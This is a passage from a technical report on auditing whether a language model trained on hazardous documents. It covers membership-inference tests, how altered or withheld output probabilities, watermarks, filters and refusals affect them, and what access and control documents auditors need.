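The auditor should also name the most exposed documents in advance and give reasons for choosing them, because the highest-scoring documents in any large collection will look suspicious. If the auditor names 20 and tests each at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one is about 2%. Setting a threshold this strict requires several thousand comparable non-members.

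### Asking for the loss function

The auditor should ask for the code that computed the loss in each training stage and check whether it left out any tokens, raised the loss on any, or treated some sources differently. Different treatment can be innocent, since Hans and colleagues suggest reserving the goldfish loss for high-risk sources to limit its drawbacks. But if the suspect documents had a different loss from the control documents, success on the controls would overstate the test's power to detect the suspect documents. Dual-purpose training also requires a reference model trained on similar text, so the auditor should ask whether the developer had one.

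Knowing the training loss can make a better membership test possible. If the developer used the goldfish loss and discloses the hashing rule, the auditor can work out which tokens of a suspect document would have been dropped from the loss. If the document was in the training data, the model should predict the other tokens unusually well and the dropped ones less so. Hans and colleagues saw a strong form of this pattern when they trained a model on repeated passages with a quarter of the tokens dropped. When the model was prompted to reproduce those passages, its first error fell on a dropped token in 81% of cases. The auditor would still need non-members for comparison, because the rule also drops the token that follows some common phrases, which makes those tokens harder to predict in any document. Nobody appears to have tried this as a membership test, and it requires the probability of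 each token, not just an average.

Apertus's developers published their training code, data scripts and checkpoints, so anyone can check what loss they used. If a developer refuses to disclose its loss, the auditor can't rule out dual-purpose training, and a negative result from standard tests is weaker evidence that the documents weren't in the training data.

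## Testing a model whose outputs have been altered

Deduplication, private training and modified losses all weaken the trace that a document leaves in the model. A developer can also keep the model as it is and alter its outputs, by adding noise to the reported probabilities, rounding them, listing only the largest few or blocking certain text. An auditor can avoid this problem by running the stored weights, but an auditor who relies on the developer's interface has to check whether the reported probabilities are the ones the model computed.

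Developers have ordinary reasons to alter a model's outputs. Adding noise can protect the people whose records are in the training data, and reporting fewer probabilities makes a model harder to copy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that researchers have used reported log-probabilities to recover proprietary details of language models, including part of their final layer.

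### MemGuard

The best-known early method, *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019), was designed for classifiers trained on sensitive records such as medical data. Such a classifier returns a confidence score for each category. The scores add up to 1, and the category with the highest score is the predicted label. Many membership tests of the time were small classifiers trained to recognise the scores a model typically gives to members.

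MemGuard relies on small, carefully chosen changes to an input that can make a classifier give the wrong answer. The defender trains its own membership classifier and looks for a small change to the model's scores that makes this classifier rate membership and non-membership as about equally likely. The altered scores must still add up to 1, and the predicted label must stay the same. On a dataset of places that people had visited, the strongest test distinguished members from non-members with 81.1% accuracy when the model had no defence. When enough noise was added to the scores, the accuracy of every test that Jia and colleagues tried fell to 50%, the same as random guessing.

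*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that membership can still be detected when a model's scores have been altered. The test ignored the scores and instead made thousands of small random changes to a record, counting how often the predicted label stayed the same. A model's predictions tend to be more stable on records it trained on. MemGuard never changes a label, so it had no effect on this test.

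| Dataset | Score-based test, no defence | Score-based test, MemGuard | Label-only test, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Places visited | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |

These were small, heavily overfitted classifiers, so an auditor can't expect similar accuracy on a language model. But the weakness is built into the design, and newer defences share it. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) adds noise to the logits and losses of models that detect software flaws, but still takes the predicted label from the original logits. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a label-only test uses only generated text.

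Even tests that use the scores can work again if the tester adapts them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that Jia and colleagues had mostly tried MemGuard against tests tuned on undefended models. According to the 2021 survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, Song and Mittal later found that tests based on simple metrics still worked against MemGuard.

Researchers have measured the effect of altered outputs much less on language models. *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) calls defences of this kind "underexplored". *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that adding noise to the logits of safety classifiers weakened membership tests, but the loss of accuracy varied substantially between models. An auditor has to calculate the effect on a test that uses whole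 documents.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

If the developer draws new noise for each query, the auditor can send the same document k times and average the answers, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k. Jia and colleagues prevented this by tying the noise to the input, so that the same record always gets the same altered scores.

In the OLMo 2 experiment with the same-seed twin, an average effect of 0.0221 nats per token and a standard deviation of 0.0309 within pairs meant that the auditor needed 13 pairs. Suppose that the developer's interface adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each document's average log-likelihood. The auditor runs the reference model, so its scores have no added noise. Each pair contains two documents, so the noise variance counts twice:

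standard deviation of the differences = √(0.0309² + 2 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.0772

d = 0.0221 / 0.0772 ≈ 0.286

n = 6.19 / 0.286² ≈ 76

| Noise | Queries per document | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 |
| Fresh | 1 | 76 |
| Fresh | 10 | 19 |
| Fresh | 100 | 13 |
| Fixed | any number | 76 |

The pooled test still works against fixed noise, because independent noise averages out across documents, but it needs about six times as many pairs. A test on one document can't average out the noise, so its AUC would fall from 0.767 to roughly 0.6 if the scores follow a bell curve. Noise affects auditors with a poorer reference proportionally less, because their scores are already more scattered. With the published checkpoint as the reference, for example, the pooled test would need about 150 pairs instead of 87, assuming the same average effect.

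The calculation assumes that the noise is independent of membership. If the interface consistently lowered the scores of suspect documents, testing a larger collection would not help.

### Rounded and missing probabilities

Rounding usually weakens a membership test only slightly. When Jia and colleagues rounded the confidence scores to one decimal place, one test on the location data was 72.9% accurate, compared with 73.0% without rounding. For a language model, rounding each token's log-probability to one decimal place adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.03, which almost vanishes in an average over 1,000 tokens. If the developer rounds only the document's average, the whole error remains, and the auditor in the example would need about 34 pairs instead of 13. The auditor should therefore ask for each token's log-probability.

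Missing log-probabilities are a bigger problem. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints (separately addressable model services) they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. These covered only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each position. A technical document contains many tokens outside the top 20, and for those the auditor knows only that the log-probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. Chauvin and colleagues filled the gaps with that lowest value, which was adequate for detecting changes in a model. In a membership test, the same method would discard any gain in the log-probability of a token that stayed off the list. They did not run membership tests, so their results don't show how much statistical power would be lost.

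### Watermarks

A text watermark helps people recognise AI-generated text. In one common scheme, the program uses the preceding token to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then raises the logits of the green ones before choosing the next token. Watermarked text therefore contains more green tokens than expected by chance.

If the interface reports probabilities after watermarking, the watermark raises or lowers the reported probability of each token in a suspect document according to the token's colour, which is unrelated to membership. The colours are the same each time, so the watermark acts as fixed noise.

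In *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation*, Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues (2024) ran five membership tests on five language models with and without watermarks. Watermarking lowered the AUC by up to 14.2 percentage points for four of the tests and by up to 16.4 points for the fifth, which uses a smaller model as reference. Many of the drops were much smaller. On Wikipedia passages with Llama-30B, the AUC fell from 0.720 to 0.706 for the plain perplexity test and from 0.681 to 0.638 for a test that compares each passage with its lower-case version. The second test's AUC may have dropped more because the two versions contain different tokens, which the watermark may favour differently, so it adds separate noise to each version's score.

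These figures do not show how much membership evidence a watermark hides, because the Wikipedia members and non-members also differ in date.

An auditor who knows the watermarking scheme can undo much of its effect on the test by dividing each green token's probability by the factor the watermark applied. The correction is approximate, because raising some logits also lowers the probability of every other token by an amount that varies with position. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues applied it to a test based on the least probable tokens, the AUC improved in 95% of cases, by up to 4.8 points. The auditor should first ask the developer for the probabilities from before the watermark, which would be simpler than correcting for it.

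### Filters that reveal the training data

Some developers, such as GitHub with its coding assistant Copilot, add a filter that stops a model from outputting text copied from its training data. This prevents an auditor from extracting a suspect document. However, *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that the filter can provide better evidence than the model itself that the document was in the training data.

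Suppose a filter blocks every 20-token sequence that occurs in the training data. If the model outputs a 20-token sequence, that sequence was not in the data. But failing to output a passage doesn't show that it was in the data, because the model may just give it a low probability. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore made the passage very likely. They repeated it many times in the prompt and stopped partway through the last copy, where almost any capable model would complete the pattern. If the model still didn't complete it, the filter had probably blocked it.

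The researchers tested the method on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, with a simulated filter. It was over 99.9% accurate at determining whether a candidate token continued a blocked sequence. They then tested Copilot on code that programmers had added to a popular project at different times. Copilot could produce all the tested code added after October 2021, which suggests that its training data was collected around then. The method made some errors on earlier code, probably because Copilot's filter also seems to block near-matches. Differentially private training does not protect against this method, because the filter uses the training data directly.

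A blocked passage shows an auditor only that it matches the filter's list. Debenedetti and colleagues put 1,000 private encryption keys on the simulated filter's list without training the model on them, and still recovered about 90% of the keys. An unblocked passage is good evidence that the developer didn't train the model on it only if the list covers all the training data, so the auditor needs to check how the developer compiled the list.

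A safety filter may block a weapons protocol because of its content, whether or not the model trained on it. The auditor should therefore run the same procedure on comparable documents that the model did not train on. If the system blocks these as often as the documents being tested, the blocking is not evidence of membership.

### Signs of alteration

The easiest check for added noise is to send the same query many times. Some variation is normal, because servers process each request alongside a changing mix of others and on different machines, which slightly changes the results. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log-probabilities fluctuated around stable averages. Much larger fluctuations would suggest added noise. Perfectly stable answers are only weak evidence against it, because a developer could add the same noise each time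 a query is repeated.

The auditor can also add up the probabilities. Allowing for rounding, a complete set should sum to 1 and a partial list to no more than 1. A wrong total means the numbers have been changed, but a correct total is only weak evidence that they haven't, because MemGuard is designed to preserve it.

The auditor can also check the reported probabilities against sampled text. If the interface reports a probability of 30% for a token, that token should appear in about 30% of samples, provided that the sampling settings and any watermark leave the probabilities unchanged. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a share of 40% would be a clear warning of alteration. Small alterations are much harder to detect. A shift of 0.05 in the log-probability turns 30% into about 31.5%, and the auditor would need about 8,000 samples for that difference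 to reach three standard errors.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest comparing a score-based test with the simplest label-based one, which counts every misclassified record as a non-member. On the hospital records, the label-based test was 73.9% accurate, while the score-based test was only 50% accurate under MemGuard. The score-based test has more information, so it should not do so much worse. Similarly, if a text-only test detects the control documents in a language model but a log-likelihood test does not, the auditor should suspect the reported log-likelihoods.

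*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a more sensitive check. Just before the final layer, nearly all current language models rescale their internal state to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. The final layer stretches and rotates that sphere, so the model's logits always lie on a particular high-dimensional ellipse. Someone who has the final layer's parameters can reverse the transformation and see whether the result has the right length. Noise added after the final layer would almost certainly change that length. The check correctly matched outputs to their source among four open models and distinguished OLMo 2 from its own second-to-last checkpoint. However, it requires a value for every token in the vocabulary, and a dishonest developer could use the model's parameters to compute false values that lie on the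 ellipse.

The strongest check is to run the same documents through the interface and the stored weights. A difference does not prove bad faith, since providers may, for example, store a model at lower numerical precision to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models produced a different distribution of text from Meta's published weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that allows for such legitimate differences. The test stayed within its intended false-alarm limit on 26 honest endpoints and could detect a provider that substituted another model for 10% of requests.

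A provider might also recognise an audit and answer it differently, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. An auditor of hazardous documents can't disguise the queries like this, because the test has to use the documents themselves. The comparison with the stored weights should therefore include the suspect documents and their matched non-members, not just neutral prompts. The membership effect can be as small as 0.02 nats per token, so the average difference between the two sets of scores needs to be much smaller than that.

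The auditor should repeat a few fixed queries throughout the audit to detect changes in the served model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints and found that those from the provider Fireworks changed about twice a year on average. Their method, which compares average log-probabilities for a single output token, can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

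## Testing a model that does not reveal token probabilities

Many commercial interfaces return only text, so an auditor has no reported probabilities to check for alteration and must estimate a document's log-likelihood or use a different statistic. Several research groups have developed ways to do this, and some report results close to those of tests that use full probabilities. Few of those results persist when members and non-members are comparable.

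### Four levels of access

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Generated text | Overlap between continuations and the real document, rough estimates of token probabilities, similarity to other models' answers |
| A few top probabilities | The likeliest tokens at each generated position | Exact log-probabilities for listed tokens, an upper limit for the rest |
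| Full logits | A score for every possible token at every position | Average log-likelihood, the reference-corrected score, scores based on the least probable tokens |
| Weights | The model itself | All of these without relying on the developer's interface, plus tests that use the model's internals |

Scoring a document from a short list of top probabilities takes many requests, because interfaces usually report the list for text that the model generates, not for text that the user supplies. OpenAI's documentation, for example, describes an option to include log-probabilities "with assistant messages". The auditor has to supply the document's opening, request one token, look for the document's real next token in the list, add the real token to the opening and repeat, so a paper of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 requests.

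Most tests do not require full logits. The average log-likelihood and its reference-corrected version use only the log-probability of each token in the document.

### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI has restricted log-probabilities for its reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, users can request log-probabilities only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return only text.

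Google introduced log-probabilities and later withdrew them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Google's Vertex AI service would show the probability of each chosen token and its top alternatives. By April 2026, users were reporting in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 and 3.1 had begun to fail. A developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a fault in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. A reply posted by August 2026, apparently from Google staff, said that the interface was working as intended and that log-probabilities were "no longer returned for 3.X models". It gave no reason and did not cover later series.

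*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude returned only text in 2025. Developers can change what their models return within months, as Google did, so an auditor should check the documentation for the exact model and record the date. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can run it and compute any token probability directly.

### Estimating probabilities one token at a time

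The first text-only tests for language models followed the label-only approach for classifiers. The tester changes a prompt slightly and checks whether the model's continuation stays close to the real text. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried three versions on Pythia 6.9B and got AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, as reported in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. They suggest that a model sees most pretraining texts only once or a few times, so its output is barely more stable on members than on non-members. Changing whole words is too coarse to reveal such a small difference.

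The PETAL test uses the meaning of the model's generated token to estimate the probability the model gave the document's next word. When that word is "rapidly", the model probably gave it a fair probability if it writes "quickly" but not if it writes "never". The test has four steps.

1. The tester takes an open model, called the surrogate, and gives it the document's opening, one token longer each time. At each position, the tester records the log-probability of the real next token and how similar in meaning that token is to the one the surrogate generates.
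2. A linear regression on these pairs gives a formula that converts similarity into log-probability.
3. The tester gives the suspect model the same openings and measures the similarity between each token it generates and the real one.
4. The formula turns those similarities into estimated log-probabilities. The tester averages them and classifies documents above a threshold as members.

Similarity and log-probability had an average correlation of 0.765 within a document. The slope of the regression was similar for four models, so the surrogate does not have to closely resemble the suspect model. PETAL takes only one token from each request because, once the model has written a wrong word, the rest of its continuation carries little information about the document.

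The test takes about n requests and n²/2 input tokens for a document of n tokens. That is around 8,000 input tokens for a 128-token passage but 50 million for a 10,000-token paper, so an auditor would have to test excerpts of long documents.

PETAL nearly matched a test that uses the model's real perplexity. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia texts, both had an AUC of 0.64 for Pythia 6.9B. On MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, PETAL averaged 0.67 and the perplexity test 0.70. The gap was larger on arXiv papers, where PETAL scored 0.58 and the perplexity test 0.66. He and colleagues suspect that LaTeX code and special characters interfered with the surrogate. Technical protocols full of formulas could cause the same problem.

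Neither dataset shows that PETAL detects membership this well. WikiMIA's members are older than its non-members, the same mismatch that produced a false AUC of 0.7 for Maini and colleagues. He and colleagues don't state which version of MIMIR they used. Their perplexity test scored as high on GitHub code as the one in *AttenMIA*, even though their texts were only 32 words long, which should have made detection harder. Their non-members therefore probably differed from the members in content too. The same doubt applies to their finding that deduplication hardly weakened any test. PETAL's AUCs of 0.67 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 0.61 for Gemini 1.5 Flash also come from members and non-members that differ in date.

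The comparison between the two tests is more reliable than either test's AUC. PETAL ranks texts almost as the real log-likelihood does, so it shares its weaknesses. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the plain log-likelihood had an AUC of only 0.519. He et al. note that a tester could correct for each text's difficulty, but they did not try this.

A rough calculation suggests that an auditor who sees only text needs more document pairs, even with a nearly ideal reference model. Suppose the auditor samples one token at every position of a 1,000-token document and counts how often it matches the real one. If the model normally gives each real token a probability of 30%, the auditor expects 300 matches. One exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment raised probabilities by about 2.2%, which would yield 307 matches, but chance alone moves the count by about 14. This noise reduces the standardized effect, d, from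 0.71 to 0.30, so the pooled test needs 70 pairs instead of 13, or 140,000 requests. Taking ten samples per position would reduce the requirement to 18 pairs but would take 360,000 samples. Real documents also contain many improbable tokens that the model would almost never generate, so the actual requirements are probably higher.

The calculation also assumes an interface that continues the supplied text. A model that reasons first or replies as an assistant may start with something else. In its guide, OpenAI also tells users to remove the settings that control sampling when reasoning is on, so neither PETAL nor the counting test could run as designed on GPT-6 Astra.

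### Comparing continuations with the real text

A cheaper test is to have the model write long continuations of a text. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* that a model should sometimes reproduce fragments of a text it trained on, even if it can't recite the whole.

1. The tester gives the model the first half of the document and asks it to continue.
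2. The tester collects many continuations, each as long as the missing half. Hallinan and colleagues used 50 for most datasets and 100 for books.
3. For each continuation, the tester calculates coverage, the share of the real second half that lies in word sequences that also occur in the continuation. Only sequences above a minimum length count.
4. The tester combines the scores, for instance by taking the highest, and compares the result with a threshold.

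Suppose the real second half has 100 words and a continuation shares two sequences with it, one of six words and one of four. Coverage is 10% if the minimum sequence length is four words, but 6% if it is five. Hallinan and colleagues chose such settings on a small set of labelled examples, so an auditor would need control documents to do the same.

Generating fifty continuations of a 1,000-token document uses about 50,000 input and output tokens, compared with about 500,000 for PETAL. Collecting more continuations improved the results. The coverage test also did better than an earlier text-only test, which shows the model a real passage among paraphrases and asks which one is genuine. The earlier test performed close to chance on most datasets.

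Hallinan and colleagues checked how dates affect the coverage test. The test had an AUC of 0.83 for GPT-4o when separating Wikipedia articles written before 2017 from those written after March 2024. The AUC fell to 0.55 on a harder dataset built from old and new versions of the same articles, so most of the apparent success had come from differences in date and topic. The harder dataset may understate the test's power, because a model trained on the old version of an article will also have learned much of what is in the new one. The two versions also still differ in date, and the researchers could only presume which versions OpenAI had used.

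Results on the Pile are better evidence because its training and test portions come from a random split. The coverage test had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.54 there on four Pythia models.

| Test and model | Data | Text only | Real loss or perplexity | Difference between members and non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETAL, Pythia 6.9B | WikiMIA | 0.64 | 0.64 | Date and topic |
| PETAL, Pythia 6.9B | MIMIR, average | 0.67 | 0.70 | Probably content |
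| Coverage, GPT-4o | Wikipedia, split by date | 0.83 | – | Date and topic |
| Coverage, GPT-4o | Versions of the same articles | 0.55 | – | Date of version |
| Coverage, LLaMA 65B | Versions of the same articles | 0.64 | 0.57 | Date of version |
| Coverage, Pythia 6.9B | The Pile | 0.53 | 0.55 | Random split |

The Pile result is tiny but probably real, because with about 900 documents in each group, chance moves the AUC by only about 0.014. If the scores follow a bell curve, a pooled test needs roughly 600 to 1,100 pairs for 80% power at an AUC of 0.53 to 0.54. A test that compares the loss with that of a smaller Pythia model had an AUC of 0.60 on the same data, which requires about 97 pairs.

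The coverage test's other high scores have similar problems. The test reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 on books with GPT-3.5 models, but the presumed members were famous works and the non-members were books published after 2023. It also reached 0.72 to 0.85 on the fine-tuning data of the Tülu models, where the non-members came from different datasets. Models retain fine-tuning data better than most pretraining data, so some of this effect may be real, but the experiment can't show how much.

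### Dataset inference from answers alone

Zhou and colleagues tested whole collections without any probabilities. Their method suits fine-tuning datasets made of questions and answers.

1. The tester takes five open models that did not train on the suspect dataset, and fine-tunes a copy of each on it.
2. The tester puts the dataset's questions to all ten models and keeps those for which fine-tuning moved every model's answer clearly closer to the dataset's answer.
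3. The tester puts the remaining questions to the suspect model, three times each. A question counts as positive if the suspect model's answer is clearly closer to the fine-tuned copy's answer than to the original's, for all five pairs.
4. If more questions are positive than negative, the tester concludes that the suspect model trained on the dataset.

The second step is essential. When Zhou and colleagues skipped it, the method classified every model as not trained on the data, including those that were, because both groups of models answered most questions similarly.

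Preparation took 4 to 18 hours per dataset on one powerful graphics processor, and testing a suspect model took less than half an hour. For each of four datasets, the method correctly identified all 20 models trained on it and all 20 that were not. It still detected the trained models when another model rephrased their answers.

It is easy to tell that a model was not trained on the suspect dataset if its training data looked nothing like that dataset. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a harder check. They split each dataset in half, removed near-duplicates, trained models on one half and tested whether the method would wrongly identify them as trained on the other. It made this error in 5 of 100 cases, and using more reference models with more varied designs corrected three of the five. The objection about dates and topics applies much less to this result than to the AUCs on Wikipedia, because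 the two halves come from the same source.

This method doesn't carry over easily to hazardous pretraining documents. The models in these experiments had trained directly on the questions and answers, for three or four passes in the researchers' own runs. A pretraining document, however, may appear once among trillions of tokens. An auditor would also have to turn papers into questions and answers, then fine-tune five models on hazardous material. As with the likelihood-ratio test of Hayes and colleagues, this would create new models with the knowledge the filtering was meant to keep out. The method also assumes that the developer used most of the collection.

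### When the model refuses

All of these tests require the model to generate text. A commercial model may refuse to continue a weapons protocol whether or not it was trained on it. Separate safeguards can also stop a response partway. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-5.6 models run with biology and cybersecurity classifiers that can block or refuse output as the model generates it, sometimes on legitimate work.

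A refusal shares almost no text with the document, so a careless auditor would score it as evidence of non-membership. This can reverse the result of a pooled test. Suppose that average coverage would be 12% for suspect documents and 10% for comparable non-members if the model always answered. If the model refuses to answer for half of the suspect documents and a tenth of the non-members, and the auditor counts each refusal as zero, the averages fall to 6% and 9%, so the suspect documents now score lower than the non-members.

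The auditor should record refusals as missing data. In the same example, if refusals are independent, the model answers for both documents in only 45% of pairs, so a test that needs 600 complete pairs has to start with more than 1,300. The model may also complete some continuations of a document and refuse others. If the auditor takes the highest score from 50 continuations of one document but from only five of another, the first is likely to score higher just because it had more attempts. The auditor should compare equal numbers of completed continuations of equal length.

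Dropping refusals also changes what the test measures, because the documents that remain are probably the mildest. A safety filter applied in good faith could have let those through, so evidence that the developer trained on them does little to show whether it trained on the more dangerous ones. None of the three studies tested hazardous documents, so the size of these effects is unknown.

Refusals largely stop being a problem if the auditor can see the probabilities of supplied text. The auditor submits the whole document and reads the log-probability of each token, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. Top probabilities for generated tokens don't help in the same way, because the most likely first token may begin a refusal.

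### Public users and authorized auditors

Developers have commercial and security reasons to withhold token probabilities from the public. Zhou and colleagues argue that companies selling access to a model have little incentive to return probabilities, since the text alone brings in the revenue. Log-probabilities can also expose proprietary details of a model. An auditor therefore can't treat a text-only public interface as a sign of concealment.

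These reasons are much weaker for an authorized auditor, whose identity the developer knows and who can agree to confidentiality. The developer needs to return only one log-probability for each token of a few hundred documents, which reveals far less about the model than unrestricted public access would. It can return these values through a private interface, under terms the two sides settle before the audit.

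If the developer refuses, the auditor can still run a text-only test, but a negative result will mean little. The coverage test's best AUC on the Pile was 0.54. At that AUC, an auditor with 100 pairs would have only about a 26% chance of detecting a collection that the developer had used, even if the model never refused to answer.

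## Setting access conditions and control documents for the audit

By the time an auditor sends the first query, earlier choices have largely determined what a membership test can show. The audit should follow a fixed order:

1. Fix the claim and the collection of suspect documents.
2. Secure access to the model and to as much of its training history as possible.
3. Measure the test's power on this model with control documents.
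4. Run the test on the suspect documents.
5. Seek evidence that does not pass through the model, such as the training data itself, and test the model's knowledge separately.

An auditor who looks at the suspect documents' scores before finishing the third step can choose controls and thresholds that favour one answer, even without meaning to.

### Fixing the claim and the collection

Developers' safety claims are often too vague to test. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims from the public disclosures of 12 model developers and found that only 21% could be verified directly from the information released with them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of methods and lack of access.

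The two filters in *Deep Ignorance* show how much the wording of a filtering claim matters. The stronger one removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final training stage. The weaker one did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. A developer could call either model "filtered", although many papers that mention pathogens would be missing from one model's training data and present in the other's.

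The claim should therefore name the class of documents, the rule for recognising them and the training stages it covers. The auditor then lists the suspect documents, fixes the exact text of each and runs the developer's own filter over the list. If the filter clears a document, the developer could have filtered honestly and still trained on it, so the auditor should analyse that document separately.

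The developer should commit to its evidence before it sees the auditor's suspect list. It can do this by giving the auditor hashes of the weights, checkpoints, logs and data files, which would expose any later change. The auditor can give the developer a hash of the suspect list at the same time, so that neither side can adjust its material to suit the other's.

### What each kind of access adds

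*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal computations and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers records such as code, documentation and training data. When the paper was written, the publicly known external audits of leading models had been mostly black-box.

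Two of Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box audits apply here. A developer that knows the tests can change how the model responds to them without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal by a safety filter looks like a refusal by the model. Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned with harmful behaviour and did not study membership tests, but the OLMo 2 experiment measures some of the gains.

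| Access | What it adds to a membership test | Measured gain in the OLMo 2 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Log-likelihoods that the developer's servers can't alter, and fine-tuning tests | – |
| Base checkpoint from before post-training | Less scattered scores | 13 pairs instead of 21 |
| Checkpoints saved during training | The trace soon after exposure, before later training wears it down | For early documents, a trace nearly five times as large |
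| Retrained reference | A close estimate of each document's score without membership | 14 pairs instead of 87 |
| Training code and logs | Copy counts, loss functions, data order and filter decisions | – |

The checkpoint series may be the most neglected item. Banaei and colleagues followed the trace by comparing each checkpoint with the twin's checkpoint from the same step. A real auditor would more likely subtract the previous checkpoint's score from the current one. That difference also reflects everything else the model learned between the two checkpoints, so the auditor still needs matched non-members.

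Developers worry that giving auditors this much access would leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but can't copy its parameters. This is enough for every test described here. Another option is a secure room on the developer's premises. As a precedent for on-site inspection, Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. On-site work also suits an auditor who doesn't want to send a collection of weapons-related texts over a commercial interface.

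Cryptography may eventually let an auditor trust the scores without access to the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to its weights. The auditor then chooses texts, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on them, which is what a membership test needs. Proving the operations covered by the benchmarks took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion.

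### Control documents

A control document is one already known to be in the training data (a member) or not in it (a non-member). Members show whether the test can detect membership at all in this model, and non-members show how high a document can score without having been in the training data.

The auditor should draw the known members at random from permitted sources close to the suspects' subject, such as ordinary virology papers. If the developer picked them, it could choose documents that the model had seen many times. With a filter like the weaker one in *Deep Ignorance*, the documents that the blocklist flagged but the classifier cleared are especially useful, because they are known members about as close to the forbidden subject as permitted text can be.

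The controls have to match the suspects in domain and copy count, as the OLMo 2 results show. They should also match in length. When Banaei and colleagues tested a set of long arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.587 using only the first 16 tokens of each paper and 0.726 using the first 4,096. Scoring the rest of each paper added almost nothing. A 4,000-token control would therefore overstate the test's power on a 200-token suspect, but a mismatch between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens hardly matters.

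Good non-members are harder to find than members. Shi and colleagues had the complete training data of OLMo 2 and still had to drop several domains from their benchmark. They had no non-members from the same source for Wikipedia, and none of their candidates for pretraining's arXiv papers passed the check for overlap with the training data. An auditor of a closed model might use the developer's validation data, if the developer split it off at random and never trained on it. For future models, the developer could do better by pairing up a few hundred permitted technical papers before training and letting an outsider flip a coin to decide which paper in each pair to include, as in the OLMo 2 experiment.

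The auditor uses the control pairs to estimate the standardized effect, d, for this model, and from that the number of suspect pairs the audit needs. Suppose 200 control pairs give a d of 0.3. Sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 0.16 to 0.44, so the audit could need anywhere from 32 to about 240 suspect pairs for 80% power, and the auditor should plan for the larger number.

If the test misses the controls, a negative result on the suspects is uninformative. With a d of 0.05 and 100 suspect pairs, the test would have only about a 13% chance of detecting a collection that the developer had used. The auditor should then report that the test didn't work on this model, and either leave the suspects unscored or label their scores as exploratory.

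Success on the control documents is less conclusive than failure. The developer could have treated the suspect documents differently from everything else, for instance with a different loss or stricter deduplication, and the controls would not reveal it. Choosing controls close to the forbidden subject reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, because the developer can limit the different treatment to exactly the documents its filter flags. A measured power of 80% therefore applies to the suspect documents only if the developer treated them the same way as the controls, and only the code, logs and data can provide evidence of that.

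### Natural identifiers

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings that already occur in web text, such as cryptographic hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format. A new string is almost certainly not in any training data, so it can serve as a non-member.

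1. The auditor extracts the identifiers from the suspect collection.
2. For each one, the auditor generates 127 new strings of the same type.
3. A classifier combines several membership scores and ranks the real identifier among its 127 imitations.
4. If the model never trained on the collection, every rank is equally likely. A statistical test checks whether the real identifiers rank too high or too low for that.

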